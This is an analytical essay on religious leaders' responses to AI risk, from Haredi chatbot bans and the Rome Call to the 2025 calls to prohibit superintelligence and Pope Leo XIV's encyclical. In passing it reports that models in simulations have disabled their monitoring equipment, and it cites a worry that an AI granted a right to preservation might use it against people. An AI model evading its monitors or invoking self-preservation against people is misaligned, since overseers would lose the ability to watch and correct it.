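Most of these writers worry less about extinction than about what AI will do to people who survive. Katir discusses extinction most directly, but argues that it will not happen. The others' worries make them uncertain allies for campaigners against superintelligence, who usually say they would accept it once scientists could make it safe. Pandya and Hershock would still consider a safe superintelligence a disaster, even if it ran the world well and met every wish.

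They differ just as much in the restraint they ask for. Nevins wants a firm rule that no weapon may attack human beings without human direction, though it may shoot down a missile by itself. He accepts that an army that keeps people in charge of every lethal decision will be slower than one that does not, so he wants the laws of war to bind both. He also recalls a false alarm in 1983, when Soviet sensors indicated incoming American missiles and the officer on duty doubted the warning and waited for confirmation.

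Rabbi David Rosen, a co-president of the interfaith body Religions for Peace, wants religious leaders to influence AI much earlier. In Religions for Peace's *Marrying Wisdom to Action* (2026), he argues that profit drives technology faster than anyone can develop ethical rules for it. He says leaders should offer guidelines before people become "too intoxicated by the tools" to listen, and work with governments that can turn the guidelines into law. He admits that his movement has not been good at political action, but he is encouraged by religious work for nuclear disarmament and by a meeting in Hiroshima in July 2024 where leaders of several faiths backed ethical principles for AI. The disarmament precedent is only partly encouraging, since several countries still have nuclear weapons after decades of such work. About a billion people were already using ChatGPT every month when Rosen spoke,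 so religious leaders had missed the chance to offer guidelines before AI was widely used.

Haredi Jews, whose communities deliberately keep their distance from secular culture, have set the strictest limits on AI. Sapir reports that 25 Haredi rabbis banned AI chatbots in June 2023 as a source of heresy. Louis Keene writes in the Forward that leaders of Hasidic dynasties and religious academies met in Lakewood, New Jersey, in January 2026 and planned a communal fast, as well as technical measures to keep AI off their followers' phones. The next month, according to Israel National News, senior rabbis of the Gur dynasty forbade any conversation with AI, even for work. They called it this generation's "evil inclination," a rabbinic term for the impulse to sin.

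These bans are a practical example of Chaudhary's collective refusal, except that individual members have no say. They are meant to protect a way of life and would not stop a laboratory from building a dangerous system. They may not protect even that way of life, since *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) reports that AI has spread through Israel's ultra-Orthodox communities despite the rabbis' warnings.

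## From ethical principles to a conditional ban on superintelligence, 2019–2025

The first Christian bodies to publish statements on AI asked for much less than the Haredi rabbis did. They wanted developers and users to respect human dignity and said little about catastrophe. By the end of 2025, evangelical, Catholic and Jewish leaders had signed appeals to prohibit superintelligence until people agreed it was safe and the public accepted it.

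### Principles without a catastrophe

In April 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), which handles public policy for the Southern Baptist Convention, released an evangelical statement of principles on AI. About 65 people endorsed it at first, including the convention's president and several well-known pastors and theologians. Each of its 12 articles states what the signatories affirm and what they deny. They accepted AI in medicine, policing and war, as long as people oversaw or reviewed any lethal action. They denied that people could ever pass their moral responsibility to a machine, or give one the authority to govern. ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands* (2025), a guide to AI for churches, reprints the statement.

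The signatories expected AI to "far surpass many human abilities", but this did not frighten them because they believed that nothing people create can thwart God's plan to redeem creation. They wrote that Christians "must not fear" any technological development. The doctrine only partly supports that conclusion, since a disaster could kill a billion people and leave God's plan intact. They acknowledged the risks of people using AI "without wisdom and care", but did not consider an AI system that acts against its users' wishes.

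Russell Moore, who then led the commission, was evidently less calm. In Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), he said that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI. The same article quotes two friendly critics of the statement. David Brenner, a founder of the group AI and Faith, found it stronger on theology than on practical problems. Tripp Parker, who worked on machine learning at Amazon, called it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the people who develop AI. An evangelical AI scientist quoted in WashU's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019) found the statement disappointing. Parker's criticism matters most for catastrophic risk, because greed and rivalry could lead developers to release a system they knew was unsafe.

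The Vatican's first major initiative on AI included technology companies. On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned mainly with medical ethics, published the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020). According to Vatican News' *PAV marks first anniversary of “Rome Call AI” document* (2021), Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' food agency and an Italian government minister signed it too. The signatories committed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They wanted engineers to build ethics into algorithms from the start, an approach they called "algor-ethics". Their worries included biased algorithms, facial recognition and people not knowing that they are dealing with a machine.

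The Rome Call does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. An AI system that escaped its makers would breach the principle of reliability, but the signatories set no limit on how powerful a system could be and named nobody who could stop a company from building one. These omissions made the document easy to sign. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in January 2023, according to RenAIssance Foundation's *The Abrahamic commitment to the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2023). Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports that 11 world religions were represented at the Hiroshima event of July 2024, where 16 new signatories joined.

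Pope Francis also met AI developers through the Minerva Dialogues, a yearly gathering in Rome where engineers, business leaders and philosophers meet Church officials and theologians. He spoke to them in March 2023, the month of the open letter that called for a six-month pause. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, Pope Francis (2023) asked whether existing institutions could hold technology companies accountable, and worried that digital technology had increased inequality. He warned against algorithms that judge people by their past behaviour, because they leave no room for mercy or the hope that someone can change.

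Francis ended with the Tower of Babel, which preachers often use to warn against technological ambition. He repeated that warning but focused on a story in which the builders mourned every brick that fell and ignored the workers who fell. He did not mention machines that people might be unable to control.

Three months later, just after AI scientists had published their one-sentence warning about extinction, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention met in New Orleans. In *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, they acknowledged that AI could have "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes" and called on leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate it with the utmost care. They wanted to approach it with "eschatological hope rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". Whether or not they had the scientists' warning in mind, they came close to replying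 to it when they closed by quoting their statement of faith, which holds that God will bring the world to its end "in His own time and in His own way".

The ERLC describes the resolution as the first on AI by any denomination, and The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) reports that delegates approved it overwhelmingly. The vote is therefore good evidence that active Southern Baptists wanted AI regulation in 2023, though they did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

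### *Antiqua et nova* on existential risk and idolatry

*Antiqua et nova*, written by Vatican departments and published in January 2025, discusses "existential risk" in a passage about weapons. After the document repeats Francis's call to prohibit weapons that choose their own human targets, paragraph 101 calls it "a small step" from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It says that some AI researchers therefore fear for the survival of whole regions or even of humanity, and concludes that the danger "demands serious attention".

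The researchers Bengio and Russell worry about a general-purpose system that pursues a goal nobody intended, and such a system need not start out as a weapon. The Vatican instead treated the danger as a military one, which let it connect the danger to the Second Vatican Council's condemnation of indiscriminate war. But this left out the case in which a company loses control of a commercial product in peacetime.

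In paragraph 102, the departments called the risks in the previous paragraph "theoretical" and wrote that they deserve attention, but that people who misuse AI are "the more immediate and pressing concern". They reasoned that AI, like any tool, extends human power, and that history shows what people do with power. They were right that misuse was more immediate, since criminals were already using AI, but a more distant danger can still be worse. The comparison with tools also assumes that AI will do only what somebody uses it to do. The researchers doubt this, and in simulations models have disabled the equipment that monitors them.

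In the next paragraph, the departments went further and called for "a clear stand" against every use of technology that would "inherently threaten human life and dignity". They applied this mainly to armaments, and even there they asked for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" rather than a general ban on military AI. They did not argue that the Church should oppose superintelligence. A campaigner could make that argument from the word "inherently", because a superintelligence that nobody can control threatens life whatever its owner wants.

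Paragraphs 104 and 105 discuss AGI under the heading of humanity's relationship with God. The departments called it hypothetical and noted that some scientists expect wonders from it. They worried that people who have lost touch with God may look to AI for meaning. They wrote that putting something man-made in God's place is idolatry, and that AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Bible because it can at least seem to speak. People who worshipped AI, they added, would really be worshipping humanity and would become slaves to their own work.

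Idolatry and loss of control are separate problems. People could worship a perfectly obedient AI system, and a system could kill people whether or not anyone worshipped it. In early 2025, the note gave Catholics good reasons to distrust the motives of some people who want AGI, but it contained no ruling on whether they may build it.

The note's general advice is poorly suited to catastrophic risk. In paragraph 110 the departments accepted that nobody can always predict the effects of AI at the start, and asked for appropriate responses as those effects become clearer. A school can do this with a chatbot, trying it and withdrawing it if pupils stop learning. The method fails if people discover the harm only when they can no longer switch the system off.

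### The Future of Life Institute's outreach

At a Vatican forum in October 2024, Tegmark urged the Catholic Church to distinguish clearly between AI tools that help people and what his institute calls the "hubristic pursuit of a digital god". He was using the language of idolatry to argue about control. *Antiqua et nova*, published three months later, contains a good deal about false gods but does not make this distinction.

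His visit was part of a wider programme by the Future of Life Institute, which from May 2024 published essays by religious writers and organised or supported meetings with religious leaders. The institute said its main reason was representation. It argued that most people follow a traditional religion, but that the people making decisions about AI either reject the idea of God or treat God as something humans can create. It also saw religions as long-lasting institutions with unmatched experience of organising communities. The institute wanted to help religious groups voice their own hopes and fears, and to work with them to "resist the harms" of AI. These aims can conflict, because a group's greatest fear may not be the one the institute campaigns on.

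Some meetings had more open agendas than others. In Cambridge in July 2024, Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu thinkers discussed how AI was affecting religious practice and how religious stories shape the stories people tell about AI. In Abuja that November, Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders agreed that they should help guide their country's use of AI through education and governance. The African bishops who met in Nairobi in July 2025 heard more about the institute's own concerns. Will Jones, who runs its work with religions, led sessions on the threats that the "AGI race" posed to African culture and society.

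Two later meetings gave the institute's allies access to influential people. Pandya, who wrote the Hindu essay on the institute's website, hosted one in Haridwar in September 2025, where Russell and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn joined the speaker of India's lower house of parliament and other politicians. Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative that the institute supports, arranged the other in Salt Lake City that November. Scholars and leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints discussed how to understand AI risk within their theology, and the speakers included a member of the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, one of the church's highest governing bodies.

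The institute also funds other organisations' work, including a programme to bring religious leaders into debates about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges the grant in *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*.

### The evangelical letter to President Trump

The programme's first prominent political result was a letter to Donald Trump. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who had advised Trump during his first campaign, launched it in Washington on 21 May 2025 and appeared there on a panel with Tegmark that Jones moderated. Perrigo reported in Time, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, that the institute put the letter on its website and that its representatives shared it with journalists.

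Moore wrote the letter with Trump in mind. Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) reproduces the text, in which the signatories tell Trump that he leads the world "by Divine Providence" and that America must win the AI race. "There is no alternative," they write. They want the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, and they want developers to quickly build useful tools, for example in medicine, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

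Whether these wishes are compatible depends on the goal of the race. Perrigo reports that Trump saw it as a race with China to reach AGI first. A country can't win that race while refusing to build machines smarter than people, unless somebody first learns to control them. The letter makes more sense if America is competing to build the most useful tools, since it could lead in medicine or manufacturing without building an autonomous superintelligence. But the signatories did not explain what America should do if China built one. A president who took "we must win" literally would have an excuse to ignore the limit.

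They suggested that Trump convene an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They wanted it to include people of faith and ethicists whose main motive was not commercial. The request was mild and would not have stopped any company from building the machines they rejected in the letter. Three religious leaders had made a similar request to President Carter about genetic engineering in 1980.

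Samuel Rodriguez, who leads a network of Hispanic evangelicals, signed with Moore at the start. Later signatories include Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God in the United States; the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters; and a retired English vicar. The institute invites leaders of other faiths to sign.

### The September appeal

In September 2025, scientists and others addressed a far more demanding appeal to Pope Leo XIV. The Fratelli Tutti Foundation, a Vatican body, had started the project after Leo's election that May. The Future of Life Institute credits Benanti with assembling and leading the group, while LeggeZero names the Italian journalist Riccardo Luna as its coordinator. Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari took part online.

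Boersch, a technology investor and one of the drafters, recalls in *What I Learned About Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican* that he had expected to talk mainly about medicine, productivity and education. Instead, the scientists talked mostly about risks, including a threat to humanity's existence, and were more critical of AI than public debate had led him to believe. He came away more worried about reckless people and governments than about AI itself; *Antiqua et nova* ranks these concerns similarly. He also had reservations about some of the group's recommendations and remembers lively arguments over defence.

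*Fraternity in the age of AI* starts from the principle that AI must be a tool under human control. It calls building uncontrollable systems morally unacceptable and says laws should prohibit it. It therefore argues that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "clear and broad public consent".

The "therefore" justifies the demand for control but not the demand for consent. A company might build a superintelligence that it could control perfectly but most people did not want. To rule this out, the drafters need the further premise that people who would have to live with such a technology are entitled to a say in whether it exists. They come close to stating it when they ask for AI to be developed "by and for the people".

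Unlike the signatories of the Rome Call, they also asked for a binding international treaty and an independent institution with the power to enforce it. In LeggeZero, one of the drafters compares the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency and imagines inspectors visiting large AI laboratories.

Some of the drafters' other demands are unconditional. They would never allow AI to make life-or-death decisions, in war or in hospitals. They would also never give an AI system legal personality, partly so that companies could not blame a machine for harm they had caused. LeggeZero adds that an AI system with a right to preservation might use it against people. Refusing legal personality answers the worry that an operator would hesitate to shut down a dangerous system, but it conflicts with Kalman's suggestion that humanlike machines might deserve some of the status of persons. The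 drafters also wanted people to have a right to live without AI, which Chaudhary had proposed the year before in his essay for the Future of Life Institute.

The text does not mention God or give a theological reason for any of its demands, though a bishop could endorse them all. LeggeZero stresses that the drafters, whom it describes as secular scientists, lawyers, entrepreneurs and activists, did not write only for believers.

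### Two October statements and a November letter

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. In *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The number of signatures later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

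Benanti signed, as did Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Their reasons appear in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website now dates to the following March. Moore repeated his sentence from the letter to Trump about tools and uncontrollable machines, then added that creating superintelligence was "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and unnecessary. This time he did not mention winning a race. Kim, more cautious, objected to a rush towards superintelligence without "clear and morally informed parameters", which suggests that he might accept superintelligence with such parameters.

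Russell denied that the proposal was a ban in the usual sense, saying it only required adequate safety measures. He has a point about its purpose, because a government that grounds an unsafe aeroplane has not banned flying. But nobody yet knows how to meet the conditions, so a company that obeyed would have to stop developing superintelligence.

In a poll of Americans that the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the existing unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support that claim, because someone can want regulation and still want America to build superintelligence first. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence for his cause.

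Support from the religious right did not change the government's position. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* notes that the director of the White House science office had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

Benanti, the adviser in that headline, still advised the Vatican but signed only for himself.

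Jewish and Christian leaders signed a separate statement in Rome the same week. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) dates the signing to 22 October, the day of the institute's release, while Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* gives 23 October. Moore and Kim signed this statement too, as did Rabbi David Bashevkin, Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute and others. The American Security Foundation organised both the Rome meeting and the statement, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025).

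These signatories based their position on the belief that all people bear the image of God, and so have both dignity and a responsibility to care for the world. They drew on the Rome Call, asked for AI to be accurate and transparent and to protect privacy, and refused to "idolize or worship" it. Near the end they added a "moral red line" that was not in the Rome Call: people must not develop superintelligence until they agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public".

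Few of the published comments on the meeting focus on that line, so the call for a ban on superintelligence, taken alone, exaggerates how much the subject occupied these leaders. Kristine Torjesen, who leads the Christian science organisation BioLogos, cited biased chatbots, the surveillance of minorities and autonomous weapons as her reasons for signing. Tyler Deaton, the foundation's founder, called AI the greatest current threat to religious freedom. The National Association of Evangelicals described the event as an endorsement of the Rome Call.

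The same is true of a letter that many religious leaders sent to Congress on 24 November, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). Republicans were considering overriding state AI laws, possibly through the annual defence bill, although the Senate had rejected a similar measure by 99 votes to 1 earlier in the year. The signatories wrote that they neither feared nor worshipped AI, and argued that state governments are closer to the people it affects. They wanted to protect children from predatory products, workers from opaque algorithms, and everyone from fake pornographic images of themselves.

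Kim signed this letter too, as did Kalman and a senior fellow of Organized Intelligence. The letter contains nothing about superintelligence or catastrophe. An override could also have blocked state laws against catastrophic risk, but the signatories did not make that argument. Their concerns were closer to those of the Catholic bishops who had sent Congress ethical principles for AI that June.

### How the conditions changed

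The calls for a ban are similar enough to compare phrase by phrase. The table includes Benanti's December 2025 opinion piece, in which he repeated much of the September appeal under his own name.

| Text | Condition about safety | Condition about the public |
|---|---|---|
| *Fraternity in the age of AI*, September | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | "clear and broad public consent" |
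| Future of Life Institute, October | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | "strong public buy-in" |
| Jewish and Christian statement in Christian Daily, October | "until we agree it is safe, controllable" | "desired by the broader public" |
| Benanti, December | "broad, verified scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably | "clear public consent" |

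The first condition is identical in the September appeal and the institute's statement, which is hardly a coincidence, since Tegmark helped to draft the appeal. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's website dates the institute's statement to 22 September, ten days after the Vatican meeting and a month before the public release. It is unclear which drafter proposed the phrase. The idea of a conditional halt was older and came from the secular side. The signatories of the institute's March 2023 letter had already argued that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable.

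The Jewish and Christian statement also defines superintelligence in almost the same way as the institute's press release. The contrast between useful tools and dangerous machines had spread similarly, from Tegmark's 2024 Vatican visit to Moore's letter, and then to both October statements.

Some language went in the other direction. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* had described human intelligence as open to "the True and the Good". The September drafters, many of them secular, wrote of its "orientation toward truth and beauty". Benanti reused their phrase in December, but presented it as a Christian belief about the soul.

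The differences in wording change how much public approval and safety each statement requires. Consent requires asking people and getting their agreement, for instance through a referendum or a vote in parliament. "Buy-in" could mean only that the idea polls well, which a company could try to achieve through advertising. "Desired" is stricter than either, because people often consent to things they do not want, such as surgery. The Jewish and Christian signatories therefore set the highest standard for public approval, but the vaguest for safety, since "we" gives scientists no special role. Benanti's version is stricter in requiring somebody to verify the consensus, but weaker in requiring only that people *can* build superintelligence safely. A careful laboratory might be able to do so while a careless one tries and fails.

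None of the four texts includes a test for deciding when scientists agree or which countries' publics count. The institute polled Americans, but losing control of superintelligence could kill people in Kenya and Indonesia too. Experts are so divided about the danger that a broad consensus may be a long way off, so the conditional ban could last for decades.

The conditions also leave out the religious objection in *Antiqua et nova*. If building a substitute for God is idolatry, it is wrong even when it is safe and popular. The golden calf was an idol even though the Israelites had asked Aaron for it. A believer who takes this objection seriously can still sign, because the ban would keep the idol from being built for now, but should say openly that meeting the two conditions would not be enough.

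Benanti holds that wisdom and moral reasoning belong to the soul, the "divine spark" that no algorithm can possess. A reader who commented on his essay agreed with most of it but objected that, even if people have souls and machines do not, nobody knows exactly what souls do. The commenter is right, but Benanti doesn't need the doctrine to justify a ban.

### Were religious leaders recruited?

A sceptic could say that the Future of Life Institute chose its cause first and then looked for clergy to support it. The institute had wanted to halt the most advanced AI since at least 2023. It then paid for religious programmes, sent staff to speak to bishops, hosted an evangelical letter on its website and sent the letter to the press. By the end of 2025, religious leaders were asking for a prohibition in nearly the same words as the institute. Jeremy Rifkin used a similar method in 1983, when he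 organised religious leaders to oppose altering human genes.

Defenders of the religious leaders can reply that these leaders wrote about AI long before the institute invited them to a meeting. The evangelical statement dates from 2019 and the Rome Call from 2020. These documents show that the leaders had their own interest in the subject, but not that they reached the new demand independently, because neither document includes a call for a ban on superintelligence or anything close to one.

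Support for the ban follows from what some of the religious leaders already believed, once they accept one new factual claim. In 2019 the evangelical signatories denied that people may ever hand over to AI the authority to govern, "even in a highly advanced state". If they later came to believe that companies might soon build a machine that would take this authority without being given it, they would have their own reason to oppose the machine. The institute supplied much of that factual claim.

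They also disagreed with the institute in public. The institute had called for a pause in 2023, but the signatories of the letter it hosted two years later wrote that they did not want AI to slow down. Chaudhary used his essay on its website to attack the question it had asked him to answer. If the institute had only wanted people to repeat its views, it would have chosen other writers or asked for changes.

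The charge that campaigners recruited the religious leaders is therefore too strong as an account of the leaders' moral reasons, but it is fair about their specific demand. The charge would be weaker if the leaders had tested what the campaigners told them. Before the American Catholic bishops wrote about nuclear weapons in 1983, they questioned the serving defence secretary as well as his critics. The institute's description of the Nairobi meeting mentions sessions led by its own employee but no speaker who doubted the danger.

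## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 and its reception

In May 2026 Leo XIV put the Church's teaching authority behind a position on AI in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*. The appeals of 2025 had committed only the people who signed them. According to the Holy See Press Office, he signed the encyclical on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*. He released it on 25 May.

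In *Rerum novarum*, his letter on industrial workers, Leo XIII defended private property but rejected the view, held by many employers at the time, that a wage was fair if the worker had agreed to it. He wrote that a man who accepts harsh terms because he has no choice is a victim of force and injustice, and that the state must step in when a class of people suffers a harm that nothing else can prevent. By signing his encyclical on the anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIV invited readers to see AI as another industrial revolution, in which private agreements would again fail to protect the weaker side.

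### Babel and the wall of Jerusalem

In paragraph 90 Leo uses two biblical images of building. The first is the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, people who share one language start a city and a tower reaching to the heavens, because they want to make a name for themselves and fear being scattered. God confuses their speech, and they stop building. The second is the rebuilding of Jerusalem's ruined wall in the Book of Nehemiah. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, gets the king's permission for the work. Families and guilds each take a stretch, and many people work beside their own houses. When poorer people complain that rich neighbours are taking their fields for debt, Nehemiah makes the creditors give the land back.

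Across the stories, whether building is good or bad depends on whom the work serves and who bears the burden. Leo returned to the image of building when he presented the encyclical, asking people to "keep on building the worksite of our time", according to the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* page.

Matthew Walther, a Catholic journalist, objected that Babel teaches people not to build. That reading of Genesis is hard to fault, since God does not ask for the tower to be better governed, but a general rule against building would also condemn Nehemiah for rebuilding Jerusalem's wall. Walther's objection has more force against superintelligence. The people of Jerusalem needed the wall, and it could not act on its own. It is much less clear that anyone needs a superintelligence, and its builders may be unable to control it. Someone who accepts both biblical images could therefore welcome AI in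 medicine and refuse to build superintelligence, which is close to what Johnnie Moore and Tegmark had asked for. Deciding which projects resemble the tower requires evidence about what a system can do and who will control it, which the images cannot provide.

### How Leo describes the technology

In paragraph 98, Leo writes that AI is more "cultivated" than "built", and that even its makers understand it poorly. The comparison is a good one. Engineers choose a model's general structure, training data and training method, much as a gardener chooses the soil and prunes a tree but doesn't design its leaves. Training then sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and engineers usually cannot tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer.

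AI developers also use this comparison. In April 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that his Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah was fond of saying that AI systems are grown more than they are built. Olah was one of the speakers when Leo presented the encyclical.

The paragraph also marks a change from the Vatican departments' *Antiqua et nova*, which had treated AI as a tool that extends human power. If developers cultivate AI, they may, unlike toolmakers, discover abilities or goals in it that they did not intend. The argument about loss of control starts from this possibility.

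In paragraph 106 Leo defends a slower pace of development. Paragraph 98 gives a good reason for one, since people who release a system before they understand it need time to study it, and legislators need even longer. But a slower pace helps only if somebody uses the time. A company that spent an extra six months making its model more powerful, and none testing it, would have made matters worse. A company that slows down alone may also lose its lead to a less careful rival, so it matters that Leo also called on world leaders in May for global rules to oversee the industry (The News International, *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight*, 2026).

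In paragraph 107, Leo argues that alignment is not enough if a few people decide the morality that AI follows. For example, a terminally ill woman might ask a chatbot about assisted dying. Its developer has to decide in advance how it should respond, and the same policy may apply in countries with opposite laws and customs. Even if alignment succeeds and the chatbot does exactly what the developer intended, a handful of employees whom the users did not choose will have influenced how millions of people think about death.

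This point is sound, but alignment is still necessary even if it is "not enough". A fairer way of choosing values will not help if developers cannot get a system to follow any values reliably. Leo also cannot mean that whatever most people want from AI is right, because the Catholic Church teaches that moral truth does not depend on votes. A better reason for him to want more people involved is that a small group with money at stake can easily mistake its interests for morality, and outsiders are more likely to notice.

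Paragraph 110 is about "disarming" AI. Leo has used this word broadly since the start of his papacy. Four days after his election in May 2025, he asked journalists to disarm words and so help to disarm the world. In this broad sense, disarming AI would mean keeping it out of weapons and taking it out of contests for dominance between companies and governments.

The word suggests a comparison with nuclear arms that only partly works. Inspectors can count warheads, and a country that dismantles one no longer has it. An AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and a model that helps chemists find medicines may also help them find poisons. Governments could more easily monitor the large computing centres where companies train the most powerful models, because the centres are expensive and use an enormous amount of electricity. That would control who can build such models, but it would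 not remove the harmful uses of those that already exist.

### From dignity to regulation

Leo's case for regulation runs roughly like this:

1. Every person has a dignity that does not depend on ability or usefulness.
2. People with power over others must therefore use it for the common good, meaning the social conditions that let all persons and groups flourish.
3. AI gives a few companies and governments great power over everyone else, and even its makers understand it poorly.
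4. Competition for money and power will not by itself lead them to use AI for the common good.
5. Public authorities should therefore regulate AI, across borders where necessary, and slow it down when they cannot otherwise keep up.

A non-believer can accept the first step without accepting Leo's explanation that people bear the image of God. Some utilitarians would reject the step because they value well-being rather than dignity. They can still reach something like the second step, because a utilitarian must count everyone's well-being, including that of people who own no shares in an AI company.

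The second step is harder for liberals, who may not want a government to decide what flourishing is. They could replace it with a narrower principle, that nobody may expose other people to serious danger without being accountable to them. This principle justifies safety tests, inspections and liability for harm, but not protecting jobs because work gives people a purpose, or discouraging lonely people from treating a chatbot as a friend. A secular reader who accepts it would therefore support less regulation than Leo might want, but would keep the rules most directly relevant to catastrophe.

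The third and fourth steps are claims about the world, and faith gives nobody special authority on them. An economist might object to the fourth step because competition has made cars safer, but drivers learn about crashes and can buy another make. An AI catastrophe would also harm people who had never bought the product, and a company's customers would have little reason to demand protection for them.

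The last step is the weakest, because even if companies cannot be trusted to restrain themselves, governments are competing too and may do no better. Leo XIII's argument had the same gap in 1891. Factory laws eventually protected workers, partly because an inspector could see an unguarded machine, but an inspector who examines an AI model may not know what to look for, as paragraph 98 implies. This is a reason to fund research into how models work and to write cautious rules until that research succeeds, but it also weakens any assumption that regulators will recognize a dangerous system.

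Only the argument's explanation of dignity requires a reader to believe in God. The argument therefore comes close to meeting Rawls's proviso, and a legislator could defend most of it to an atheist.

### An AI developer at the launch

Leo launched the encyclical himself on 25 May, which popes do not usually do. Olah, who leads Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, sat at the table with him. Fortune (2026) describes Olah as a billionaire and a self-declared atheist. According to Aleteia's *What did Anthropic cofounder say at the encyclical presentation?* (2026), he had the last seat at the long table, facing a room full of cardinals and monsignors.

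Olah (2026) conceded that the incentives of a leading AI laboratory can pull researchers away from doing the right thing, and concluded that it is "enormously important" to have people outside those incentives who are "willing to say hard things". This supports the fourth step of Leo's argument. The admission carries more weight because Olah is in a position to know and because an AI company would normally prefer people to trust it. However, a company can also gain a reputation for honesty by admitting a weakness in general terms, and sharing a table with the pope is an especially good opportunity to do so.

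The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* reports that no leader of a major AI company had previously argued on such a large stage that the laboratories cannot be left to develop AI alone. The stage may have been the largest so far, but the argument was not new, and it was less unusual than Olah's admission about motives. Sam Altman had asked American senators in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI models.

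Olah thanked the Church for its work and asked for more of it. He wanted religious communities, scholars, governments and others to "look closely" and "push events in a better direction", as quoted in Catholic World Report's *Anthropic co-founder points to 3 ethical challenges of AI*. Critics and regulators can both do this, but a company is free to ignore a critic. Leo wants rules that companies must obey, so Olah's welcome for "earnest, thoughtful" critics falls short of accepting what Leo asks for.

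Olah also said that Anthropic had found one conviction shared by leaders of many faiths and cultures, that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". Most people could agree to that, but it assumes that whether the technology should come is not up for decision. Chaudhary had objected to this assumption in his essay on Islam and AI, and Olah's sentence probably doesn't describe the view of the Haredi rabbis who forbade chatbots. It is also hard to reconcile with the position of Leo, who defends a slower pace and treats the speed of AI as something people choose.

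Aleteia reports that Olah separated the questions that belong to scientists from those that belong to religion and philosophy. The distinction helps in deciding whom to believe about what, but it cannot show who should make the decisions, because a decision to release a model depends on both kinds of question: how likely the model is to cause harm, and how much risk other people may be made to bear. If a company's scientists also answer the second question just because they are present when the decision is made, the result is the situation that Leo criticises in paragraph 107.

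### The argument over a pause

Campaigners for a pause read the encyclical as support for their cause, and they have some grounds for doing so. The Associated Press also understood Leo to have called for both robust regulation and a slowdown (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*). When AI researchers' warnings made headlines in September, Wysocki (2026) pointed out in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* that Leo had been talking about a pause long before.

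A slower pace, a pause and a ban are different policies. A government could slow AI by requiring several months of tests before each release, while companies kept developing new models. A pause would stop some of that development for a fixed time or until developers met a condition. The appeals of 2025 went further, since their conditions for allowing superintelligence might not be met for decades. Leo's defence of a slower pace supports the principle that people may restrain a technology that is moving too fast for them. It does not commit Catholics to any one of these policies. A Catholic could accept the principle but doubt that China and the United States would both keep to a pause.

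The investor Marc Andreessen rejects the principle. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, he argued that any slowing of AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. In November 2025, before the encyclical appeared, he mocked Leo by answering his call for moral discernment in AI with a joke image, which he later deleted.

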